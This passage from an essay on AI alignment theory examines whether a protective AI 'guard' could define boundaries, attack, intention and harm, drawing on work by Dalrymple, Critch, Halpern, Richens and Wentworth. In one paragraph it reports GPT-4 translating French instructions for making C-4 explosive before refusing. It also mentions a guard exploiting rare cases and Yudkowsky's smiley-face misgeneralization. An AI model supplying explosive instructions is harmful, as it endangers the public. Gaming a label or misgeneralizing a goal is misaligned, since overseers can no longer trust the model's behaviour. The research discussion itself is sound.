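Dalrymple suggested two more safeguards. The first was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, and to have human-level AIs reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. A commenter thought this was unrealistic because countries and advertisers already use such systems to influence people. The second was a formal criterion for deception, which would require a model of people's beliefs, though Dalrymple noted that describing human minds in terms of beliefs is not entirely accurate scientifically.

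Even where the definition of piercing works, it identifies something closer to a danger than an aggressor. The picnicker who falls onto Ada's deck pierces her boundary, and so does the drugged driver. Ada also pierces the driver's boundary when she fires back, and the guard pierces Ben's when it breaks his grip on the knife. To identify an aggressor, a designer must add a condition, such as having pierced first or having had no right to.

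### Why few values might be enough

In 2022 Dalrymple proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerning what is forbidden or required). It concerns a model that can represent possible histories of the world over a limited period. According to the hypothesis, these histories have some features that people can understand, each with a value of zero or less, that meet two conditions. Humanity will very probably survive if all the features are close to zero, and scientifically accessible technology can very probably keep them there. A feature might measure how badly anyone's boundary is violated, with zero meaning no violation.

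Dalrymple looked for a property that is implied by everything people would endorse after ideal reflection, and that in turn implies that the system does not kill everyone. Those two conditions are far apart, so there may be a simple property between them. He compared this to protecting your hearing. You can be confident that music will not damage your hearing if you keep it under 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music.

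This is a good but limited argument against assuming that safety requires a complete theory of value. Dalrymple thought boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary. According to researchers who explained his plan in 2023, he hoped to find constraints that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone discovered a better solution. Relying on those constraints for decades could be risky.

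The night watchman shows how little the goal would have to mention. Let bᵢ be the extent to which citizen i's boundary is violated and rᵢ the extent to which citizen i falls short of basic resources, both negative or zero. The watchman maximizes

U = min over all citizens i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ).

This formula omits reputation and profit, so Dev's criticism and Cora's competition do not matter unless Ada falls below the basic level of resources. It also omits aggressors. Suppose Ben is about to stab Ada, which would score −10. The watchman can stop him by breaking his wrist, which scores −3. It does so, and U rises from −10 to −3.

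But suppose that stopping Ben directly would cause him an injury scored at −5, while the watchman could also save Ada by knocking down Eli, who is in its way, causing an injury scored at −4. The formula gives knocking down Eli the better score, although he has done nothing. The watchman avoids having to define "aggressor", but bystanders lose the protection that the definition was supposed to give them.

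The formula also counts only the person who is worst off. If someone elsewhere will suffer −10 whatever the watchman does, the watchman gains nothing by saving Ada from −9. A designer could fix this by having the watchman compare the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, and then the third-worst. The designer would still need a common scale for knife wounds, imprisonment and thirst, and would have to decide who counts as a citizen. These choices require far less than a complete ethics, but mutual information does not determine them.

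Critch had another reason to think that respect for boundaries was not an arbitrary value. He speculated that colonies of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, and that people can agree more easily on preferences they can express in widely shared terms, such as information and causation. He suspected that this idea could be made into a theorem but did not prove one. Cederborg imagined a man who believes that any powerful AI must punish heretics as severely as possible. If two such men consider each other heretics, no arrangement will be acceptable to both. Shared terms would help them agree on whether someone had crossed a boundary, but not on whether heretics' boundaries should be respected.

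The strategy assumes that teaching a machine human values is much harder than teaching it a few constraints. Dalrymple has since become more optimistic about teaching values. In *Dialogue*, he described his 2025–2026 view that the most efficient way for a system to gain strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts, which makes getting the system to act well much easier than he had thought. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he recently left his post as director of the British government's Safeguarded AI program and turned to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. His change of mind does not refute the hypothesis, but it weakens his original reason for needing it.

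### Too weak or unworkable

One of Lakin's readers predicted that any precise definition of a membrane would fail in at least one of two ways. Either people could easily describe ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or everyone's membranes would overlap, making the definition unworkable. The reader noted that you could avoid the first problem by defining your membrane as your entire U.S. state. If Ada's membrane is all of Ohio, nobody can easily hurt her from outside it, but her neighbors pierce it whenever they go to work. They would need her implied consent for everything, and the membrane would no longer explain anything.

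Another commenter replied that this claim was unproven and that some less obvious membrane might let through exactly the right influences. The same commenter still conjectured that a rule about the membrane that doesn't refer to what is inside it will almost always be too weak, letting an adversary damage the inside, or too strict, frustrating the preferences of the being that lives there. The commenter expected boundaries to be a necessary part of an account of what people want, but not to replace one.

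Cederborg's example of Steve shows how a membrane can protect too little. Bob, who hates Steve and knows him well, creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without ever telling him. Predictions about what is inside Steve's membrane remain exactly as good as before, and Bob uses nothing from inside it, only his own memories of Steve. If the minds were citizens with their own membranes, the guard would stop Bob for their sake, so the example depends on leaving them off the list of beings to protect.

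Extending Steve's membrane to everything he cares about does not solve the problem, because other people care about the same things. If Steve and a stranger both care about how an AI treats a historical monument but want opposite things, the AI cannot respect both extended membranes.

The formal definitions do not obviously solve the earlier puzzle of how to tell a virus from a nutrient without mentioning preferences. Infiltration does not distinguish a virus from a nutrient, or poison from medicine. Critch's decision rule does not obviously help either, since the cell's own machinery admits both the virus and the nutrient.

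The best way to distinguish infection from feeding without appealing to preferences is that an infected cell often dies or starts copying the virus, while a fed cell keeps working as a cell. This follows Critch's idea that a living system perpetuates its own way of making decisions. However, some viruses lie dormant in cells for years and do little harm. The body also signals many of its own cells to destroy themselves, which keeps the person healthy. If survival is the test, this is an attack on the cell. Saying it isn't an attack means deciding that the person matters more than the cell.

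People must also choose where many boundaries lie. Evan Miyazono, who raised the earlier questions about fetuses, euthanasia and alcohol, also asked whether the carbon dioxide in his breath violated anyone's boundary. He found it hard to imagine a single compelling rule that covers every toxin and dose. Dalrymple's "operating conditions" would give a limit for each substance, but the limit for alcohol would depend on whose drinking counts as typical.

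A reader of Critch's post raised similar problems. A baby acquires boundaries gradually, perhaps over many years, and a dying person may lose them just as gradually. Two people locked in a tiny closet cannot have any personal space. The reader thought that people had come to treat boundaries as ends in themselves because boundaries are so useful for coordination, and that too many of them make people lonely. On this view, we should ask which boundaries would suit our situation and goals, and that is a question about values.

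### Whether the mathematics can locate Ada

If attack is defined in terms of boundaries, the guard has to find them. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) gives an argument by Sam Eisenstat that ordinary Markov blankets can't locate an agent's boundary. Such a blanket is a fixed set of variables that makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. We could draw one around a train that always runs on schedule, because we know in advance where it will be. But Ada turns left or right depending on what she sees, so no fixed set of places and times contains all of Ada and nothing else.

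Demski withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that the variables can move with the agent. For example, "the temperature of Ada's skin" can be a variable wherever Ada is. But Demski noted that this repair creates a problem. If the variables no longer belong to an underlying map of causes, it becomes difficult to say which are inputs and which are outputs, and Critch's model needs that distinction. The guard must also have a concept of Ada's skin before it can use the skin's temperature as a variable.

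The mathematician Scott Garrabrant admired Critch's post but doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts, because both sides or neither may control some features. Critch proposed calculating how much of each feature the viscera and the environment control, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant found this too approximate. How features are classified can affect the measurement of infiltration, since an influence that enters through a passive feature does not count.

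There is also experimental evidence that separation from its surroundings does not make something an organism. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that living systems have Markov blankets and that these arise generally where influences are short-range. Pearson (2026) tested this in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, using a chemical simulation whose spots grow, divide, compete and die. He recorded about 96,000 observations of spots and measured how much the chemistry just outside a spot revealed about its interior.

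Without any information about the boundary, the dependence was 0.075 nats. It rose to 0.130 when Pearson accounted for the flow of chemicals across the boundary, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and if you know the difference between two numbers, you can work out one from the other. Accounting for the chemical concentrations at the boundary lowered the dependence only to 0.061. It fell almost to zero when he included a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius.

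Pearson then repeated the test on disks of the same size that contained no spot. An even thinner band was enough to screen these empty disks from the rest of the field. A guard that looked only for screened-off regions would therefore find them everywhere, including where there was nothing to protect. The experiment covers one simulated system at single moments, whereas Critch's measure is defined over one step forward in time and also requires decision-making. The result is evidence against using screening alone, but it does not test Critch's fuller definition.

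A real organism raises the opposite problem, because it contains too many candidate boundaries. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes many nested and partly overlapping blankets within one organism, some around metabolic processes and others around sensing or making the organism's own parts. Ada's surgeon breaks the membranes of tumor cells to save her, and most people don't mind, because they value Ada and not the tumor.

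*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Confusing the two makes the mathematics look more decisive than it is. Friston's followers must add philosophical premises to get from the model to the world, and their conclusions then depend mostly on those premises. Similarly, the guard's designers can compute the infiltration across any line, but they have to supply the reason for protecting a particular one.

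Even if everyone agreed on Ada's boundary, a designer would still have to say what it means to respect it. In an exchange with Lakin in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". He knew of no framework that provided one, though he saw no fundamental reason why it could not exist. The word "trying" refers to the other agent's aim, which infiltration and piercing leave out because they describe what happens to Ada. That aim distinguishes a man who trips and falls on her from one who jumps on her.

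## Definitions built on causal models of harm and intention

Researchers have used causal models to propose formal definitions of agents, harm and intention. A designer could combine the three and define an aggressor as an agent who intentionally harms someone. If none of the three definitions contained a moral judgment, the combined definition might not either.

A causal model is a list of variables, such as whether Ben swings a knife and whether Ada bleeds, each with an equation that gives its value based on the variables that influence it. To work out what would have happened if Ben had not swung the knife, we set the first variable to "no" by hand and recalculate the others.

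### Agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slides to the other side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

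By this test, the picnicker who falls toward Ada's deck is not acting as an agent, because he would fall in the same way whatever was below him. A thermostat would not adapt either if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore counted the thermostat as an agent only when combined with the process that created it. They said the same of most systems trained by trial and error, which stop adapting once training ends. If someone buries a mine under Ada's doorstep, her guard would have to trace it back to that person to find an agent.

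This definition needs no values, but it depends on how the modeler describes the situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one model and none in another that is essentially the same, because only one of them has extra variables describing how its other variables behave. The paper offers a graded measure instead, so a designer using it would have to choose a cutoff. But the surgeon, Ben, Cora, Dev and Eli are all plainly agents, so this part of the definition rules out only rocks, weather and people in free fall.

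### Intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbor's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

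Formally, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, U its utility (a number for how much it likes the result), and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. This last condition keeps side effects out. A woman may give to charity only because she gets to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax all at once. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation.

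Suppose Ben values the money he would get by robbing Ada at 40 and the risk at −10, so that robbing her is worth 30 to him and staying at home is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, staying at home would be worth 40, more than robbing her, so he intends to get the money. If he has to cut Ada to reach the till, he intends the cut too, because the definition counts necessary steps toward a goal as intended. If he bruises her while running out, he does not intend the bruise.

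The definition also depends on what the agent believes he can influence. Ward and colleagues showed that under the earlier account in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), an agent can intend a lucky outcome that he has no power to bring about. The newer definition rules this out, so Cora does not intend a fire at Ada's shop merely because she would be glad of one.

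Foreseen harm is harder to handle. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Suppose the man with the garage knows that a tenant is asleep inside. He does not intend the tenant's death, so a guard that acted only against intended harm would not count him as an aggressor. Many legal systems also recognize indirect intent, which covers nearly certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. Adding indirect intent would count the arsonist as an aggressor, but also Cora, who can foresee that Ada will lose customers, and the pilot in a just war who foresees civilian deaths. Choosing which foreseen harms count requires a judgment about what people owe one another.

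Even a definition that requires direct intent covers some critics. Dev may publish his article so that customers will stop buying from Ada. In that case, he would not write it if they were going to leave anyway, so he intends her loss.

A guard cannot see what Ben wants, so Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioral definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once somebody guarantees that outcome. In 2024 they tested it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, it had intended the user to get medical help.

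Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 may have realized what the text was about only when the user mentioned C-4, in which case it had not intended to teach him. They also suggested that the mention may have shifted the balance between its goals, in which case it may have intended to teach him. A guard would face a similar ambiguity with people. If it offers Ben the money and he leaves, he may have wanted only the money, or he may have realized from the offer that somebody was watching.

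Researchers have not agreed on this or any other definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still calls reaching a consensus an open problem. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), common-law countries have often left the term undefined and relied on jurors to know what it means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* to the people who design a system, asking whether they built it as they did in order to cause an outcome.

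### Harm and its default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measured harm by comparing how a person fares with how she would have fared if the agent had taken a default action. If her utility is u and would have been u* under the default action, the harm is max(0, u* − u), averaged over the possibilities when u* is uncertain.

They gave the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both drugs have a recovery rate of 80%, because half of the patients the first drug doesn't help recover anyway (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). But if allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance, 10% of all patients (0.5 × 0.2) would recover untreated but die if they took the second drug. With no treatment as the default, the second drug's expected harm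 is 0.1 and the first drug's is zero.

Somebody must choose the default. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If clinical guidelines required his doctor to give him the drug that causes no allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues would use that treatment as the default, and the doctor's expected harm would be above zero. If a passing stranger with no duty to treat him failed to give him the drug, they would use no treatment as the default, and the harm would be zero. The inaction and the death are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the duty.

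Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, used a default utility instead of a default action. One of their own problem cases shows why they needed it:

1. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them.
2. If harming someone means leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been, Batman has harmed Robin, because he would otherwise have given him the clubs.
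3. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Correcting the causal model won't help, because it contains no error. Batman's decision really is why Robin has no clubs.
4. So we add a default utility, d, and require that the victim also end up below it. If d = 0, Robin is at the default and Batman has not harmed him.
5. Now suppose that Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season. It is then reasonable to set d = 1, and Batman has harmed him.

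The variables, equations and utilities can be identical in steps 4 and 5, so they don't determine the default, d. Beckers and colleagues gave no general recipe for choosing it. They considered this flexibility an advantage, since people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanizing him can express their dispute as a disagreement about the default.

Their definition also handles cases in which somebody else would have done the damage. Suppose Ben robs Ada a minute before another robber would have taken the same money. Without Ben, she would have been no better off. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the other robber took nothing. Ada would then have kept her money if Ben hadn't robbed her, so Ben has harmed her.

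But Richens and colleagues objected that a default utility can make bystanders count as harmers. In one example, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob him and wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility after he is robbed. But then Alice has harmed Bob too, because he ends up below the default and would have been better off with the clubs. In Ada's case, Eli might count as a harmer because he could have scared Ben off by standing somewhere else.

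Beckers and colleagues raised their own objection to default actions. If a patient has a rare reaction to the standard treatment, and that treatment is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues replied that the default should be no treatment when we want to know what the drug itself did. This is fair, but it leaves the choice of default to whoever is asking.

Later work still defines harm by comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines it within an AI system's internal model of the world, relative to a baseline decision and a given utility. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it relative to whichever other action we choose to compare. By opening one shop, for example, Cora might harm Ada compared with staying away and benefit her compared with opening two. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique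 of the approach, argues that evidence of such harm is available only for populations, not individuals. It contrasts counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which compares utility across a population. A guard could not use a population average to decide whether one person has harmed another.

### The rival shop

Suppose Ada's income falls from $100 a day to $60 after Cora opens her shop. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, offered a way to measure how much harm an action does. As Richens and colleagues apply it, the harm is

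max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is Ada's actual income, u′ is the most she would have had if Cora had acted otherwise, and d is the default. The default works as a cap. Cora could have raised Ada's income to $150 by sending her customers, but Ada cannot count the extra $50 as harm if her default is $100. Leaving that possibility aside, u′ is $100.

| What happens | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
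| A thief takes $40 a day from Ada's till | $100, because the money in the till is hers | 100 − 60 = $40 |
| Cora opens her shop, and the default is Ada's income if she had not | $100 | 100 − 60 = $40 |
| Cora opens her shop, and the default is what fair competition entitles Ada to | $60 | 60 − 60 = $0 |

Ada loses the same amount in every row, so a guard that knew everything about her finances and preferences could not choose between the last two. Using a default action leads to the same problem, because the harm is $40 if Cora's default is to stay away and $0 if it is to open a shop and compete fairly. Rules about competition can also produce values in between. If Cora spread a false rumor about rats in Ada's kitchen, and Ada would have earned $85 without it, then $85 is a plausible default and the harm is $25.

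Intention does not separate Cora from the thief either. The thief does not need Ada to be poorer and would be just as happy if the money came from somewhere else. If the model has one variable for his gain and another for her loss, her loss is a side effect, like the burned car, and he does not intend it. If a single variable records who has the money, he intends that she not have it. The same is true of Cora and the customers, so the thief and Cora get the same classification unless the designer models their cases differently.

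### What the designer still has to supply

Ada's utility is one input that is still unspecified. Specifying it usually requires information only about her interests, but Beckers and colleagues did not insist on using the victim's own utility. They thought we might use the parent's utility when a parent refuses a child ice cream. Whose view of a person's good counts is a question about authority, and so about entitlements.

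Values can also enter through the default, the outcome against which harm is measured. For a stabbing, it hardly matters which reasonable default we choose, because Ada was uninjured a minute earlier and would have stayed that way. We need to know only her interests. For trade, speech and failures to help, choosing a default means making a claim about what Ada is entitled to.

The designer must also specify which intended harms are permitted. Boxers intend to hurt each other, and Dev may intend to take customers from Ada. The guard intends to break Ben's grip on the knife, and perhaps his wrist, so by the combined definition it is an aggressor against Ben. The designer could avoid this by lowering Ben's default while he is attacking Ada, on the ground that he is entitled to no better, but the default would then depend on a theory of self-defense. Exceptions for consent, competition and defense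 require an account of what people are entitled to, and an exception for harm justified by a greater good, such as the pilot's, requires a full weighing of values.

Defenders of these definitions can reasonably reply that a guard could learn the default by observation. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman does not tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters' income depends on tips and they nearly always get them, the natural default includes the tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he does not. A visitor could learn which default applies without having an opinion on whether people ought to tip. Similarly, a guard could learn from statutes, court decisions and ordinary conversation that people in Ada's town may open shops and may not empty tills. The default would still contain entitlements, but the guard's designers would not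 have to derive them from a theory of justice. A definition with this default might even be closer to ordinary usage than a value-free one, since people's judgments of cause and intention depend partly on norms.

This reply is strongest where nearly everyone agrees, as they do about most robberies and most shops. But the guard has to go by the norms people accept rather than what usually happens. A default based on habit has the same weakness as the expected baseline for threats, because the guard would clear a gang that had robbed Ada for long enough.

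Accepted norms can also conflict. Beckers and colleagues described a hospital whose scanning software is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses a tumor that a human would probably have found. After the patient dies, his family compares his outcome with what would have happened under a human doctor, while the hospital argues that the only fair comparison is with outcomes under the best available policy. People accept both norms, and the causal model is the same for both.

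## Whether "attack" is a natural abstraction

A guard that learns its town's norms from statutes, court decisions and conversation must still form its own concept of attack, and people might not recognize that concept. Its designers could worry less if the structure of the world led every capable learner to the same concept. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued for several years that this happens with many concepts.

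Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the fact that no mind can keep track of everything. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of his work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon hides their effects, but the cat's position and direction matter to nearly any creature in the room. The paper divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first, universality, is that many different learners arrive at similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but a distant patch is no help in finding the speed of one particular atom.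 If attacks are like the gear's speed, a guard could learn the concept without labeled examples.

### Two conditions and a theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea an exact form. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it observes, as a doctor uses "infection" to explain both a fever and a sore throat. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate observations. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

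- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, also knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the detailed motion in one chunk gives you almost no help in predicting the motion in a distant chunk.

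Suppose that Ada and her guard explain the same events with different latents, A and G. They make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both latents satisfy mediation, but G is otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Ada can be certain that A is a function of G exactly when A also satisfies redundancy. If A is a function of G, anyone who knows the value of G can in principle work out A.

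By mediation, G must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes A if A can be worked out from either observation alone. Conversely, the guard might use X₁ itself as its latent, because once you know X₁, you can learn nothing more about it from X₂. In that case A is a function of G only if X₁ alone determines A. The guard could equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine A.

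This partly answers the worry that a machine without a human body or upbringing would find a different pattern in the same examples. For a concept that meets the conditions, the guard's body and upbringing don't matter, provided that the guard predicts the observations as well as Ada does and explains all the connections between them. However, the theorem guarantees only that G contains the information. Jenner and his colleagues had already pointed out the problem with purely information-theoretic results. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute and preserve all the information in a message, but nobody can use that information because the functions are practically impossible to reverse. Similarly, a guard's model might determine whether Ben attacked Ada although nobody could extract the answer.

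### How much survives approximation

Real observations are never perfect, so Wentworth and Lorell allowed for errors. Write H(A | X₁) for the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains on average for someone who knows X₁. If each observation leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about A, and G misses mediation by at most m bits, then

H(A | G) ≤ m + 2r.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Knowing the coin's bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

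The same formula gives a modest guarantee for the guard. Suppose half of all recorded scuffles involve a blow, and the video and the injuries each indicate correctly 99% of the time whether there was one. Each source then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Even if G satisfies mediation perfectly, the bound on the uncertainty it leaves is 0.16 bits, so the best guess based on G could still be wrong in up to 8% of scuffles.

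The bound also limits only the average uncertainty. If one scuffle in a thousand is of an unusual kind, G could reveal nothing about those scuffles and the average uncertainty would rise by at most 0.001 bits. The theorem therefore offers almost no protection in rare cases, which a guard with something to gain from the label would look for.

The assumption that Ada and the guard agree in their predictions tolerates error less well. In the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a reader hoped that rough agreement would be enough. Then, wherever a superhuman system predicts only slightly better than people do, its concepts would have to map onto theirs. The reply was that approximate agreement is not always enough for the theorems, but is enough for a variant based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favors explanations that a short program can generate. Another reader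 noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. Ben's intention and Ada's private consent are examples.

An older and weaker definition seems to suit such hidden states better. It requires only that, once you know one observation, the other adds no information about the latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", used a commenter's example. The temperature explains whether your mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The post claimed to prove that whenever a latent of this weaker kind exists, so does one that each observation nearly determines, with an error at most nine times as large. In the example, this second latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs mirrors.

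In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy reported finding a fatal flaw in the proof after spending about 20 hours on it. *Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026. One reader was still waiting for a version with a small constant, and another disliked that the new proof bounds only the sum of the errors.

If the new proof holds, it could apply to Ben's hostility, which his shouting and Ada's bruises both reflect imprecisely. Either the shouting or the bruises alone would then be nearly enough to tell whether Ben fits some coarser category, perhaps "visibly furious". But a court would want to know whether Ben meant to hurt Ada, and a calm poisoner means to hurt his victim without being visibly furious. The theorem would therefore identify a category, but not necessarily the one people use.

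### A push and a deed

On Monday, Finn pushed Ada off the strip of land they both claim. Information about the push is redundant, because any one of several sources is enough to learn of it. Different sources show whose land it was.

| Source | Reveals that Finn pushed Ada | Reveals who may use the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's bruise | Yes | No |
| A doorbell video | Yes | No |
| A passing stranger's testimony | Yes | No |
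| The registered deed | No | Yes |
| Whom the neighbors ask before crossing | No | Yes |
| A court judgment against Finn for battery | Yes | Yes, as the court saw it |

The push is redundant, since you can work it out from any of the first three sources. It is not quite a natural latent, because the bruise and the video also agree about where and how hard Finn pushed. But the argument that G must contain A requires only that A is redundant and that G mediates. Any latent that explains everything the bruise and the video have in common will therefore determine whether there was a push. A guard is very likely to learn that force passed from one person to another, whatever else it learns.

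Ownership is redundant too, although you can't infer it from the bruise or the video. You could work out who owns the land from the deed, the tax bill or whom the neighbors ask for permission, and once you know the owner, the wording of the deed is little further help in predicting where the neighbors walk. Ownership leaves so many traces because it is of little use unless other people know about it, so people register it, put up fences and teach their children not to climb them. Similarly, a county line may follow no river or ridge and still predict which police car arrives when you call. Once enough people act on a line that somebody drew by choice, a learner has to learn the line to predict those people.

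"Attack", in the sense of wrongful force, combines the fact that Finn pushed Ada with the fact that he had no right to. The court's judgment reflects both facts, and the neighbors' gossip and Finn's apology may too, but neither the bruise nor the deed does. The information that an event was an attack in this sense is repeated mainly across people's responses to it.

This makes the division between "natural" and "evaluative" less sharp. Whether Finn ought to own the strip is an evaluative question, but it is a fact that people in his town treat it as his. That fact leaves so many traces that a guard could learn who is entitled to what by observation, as a visitor learns where to tip. The result also gives some support to the philosophical argument that a word people learn from finitely many examples must have a pattern behind it.

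A remaining difficulty is that whether a system contains redundant information can depend on which observations are used to describe it. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. The particles' two positions contain redundant information, because either one reveals the side, but their center of mass and the distance between them, which physicists use just as often, contain none. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the two agents can agree on some way to divide the world into separate observations.

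The example of the strip depends on such a division, since I could find ownership only by comparing deeds with neighbors. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* made a similar complaint about circularity, contrasting work that starts from "dogs are things" with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things. Someone who already knows that ownership matters can find the records in which it appears, but a learner without that knowledge might not divide the records in the same way.

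### Whose society

Suppose the deed names Finn, but everyone on the street has treated the strip as Ada's for thirty years. The two sources now give different answers, so ownership is no longer redundant. A guard could detect this and conclude that the town has no settled answer. But it would still have to do something when Finn raised his hand, and the disagreement does not show which source to follow.

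Different societies can also have clear answers that conflict. Two villages may each teach their children that a pasture is theirs, and each village's records, fences and songs will be consistent with one another. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent is natural in a mixture of several data sources, and stays natural however the proportions of the mixture change, it is approximately natural in each source separately. A designer could use this to search for the parts of "attack" that the villages share, such as stabbing a sleeping person. A concept like "entitled to the pasture under local rules" might also meet the theorem's condition, but it would leave open whose rules apply to the pasture, which is what the villages are fighting about.

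Redundancy also fails to separate a society's rules from its habits. Suppose a gang has long collected money from a town's shops. The shopkeepers' accounts, the gang's ledger and the unbroken windows all show who gets paid. The statute book and what the shopkeepers tell trusted friends show that they think the gang has no right to the money. The guard can learn both facts, unless the shopkeepers are too frightened to leave any trace of what they think. But its designers must tell it to respect the second, and they need a reason to favor what the shopkeepers say in private over their regular payments to the gang.

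### Borders drawn by what people care about

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Unnatural Categories* (2008) that the borders of some categories depend on what people value. He compared a poison that destroys one of your kidneys with a poison that destroys most of your brain but leaves you breathing. Most people call only the second fatal. Both destroy organs, and we draw the line between them because we care much more about the brain, not because prediction requires it. He called a category unnatural if its border depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it.

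What counts as an attack depends on more than physical force. A stranger who taps Ada on the shoulder to return a dropped glove may press harder than one who strokes her neck, but many people would call only the second an assault. A physicist measuring force and area would have no reason to draw that distinction, but a learner trying to predict screams, arrests and apologies would have a very good one. An unnatural category can therefore still be learnable in a world full of people. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for cases where people have not yet decided what counts as an attack.

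*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then make the result the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

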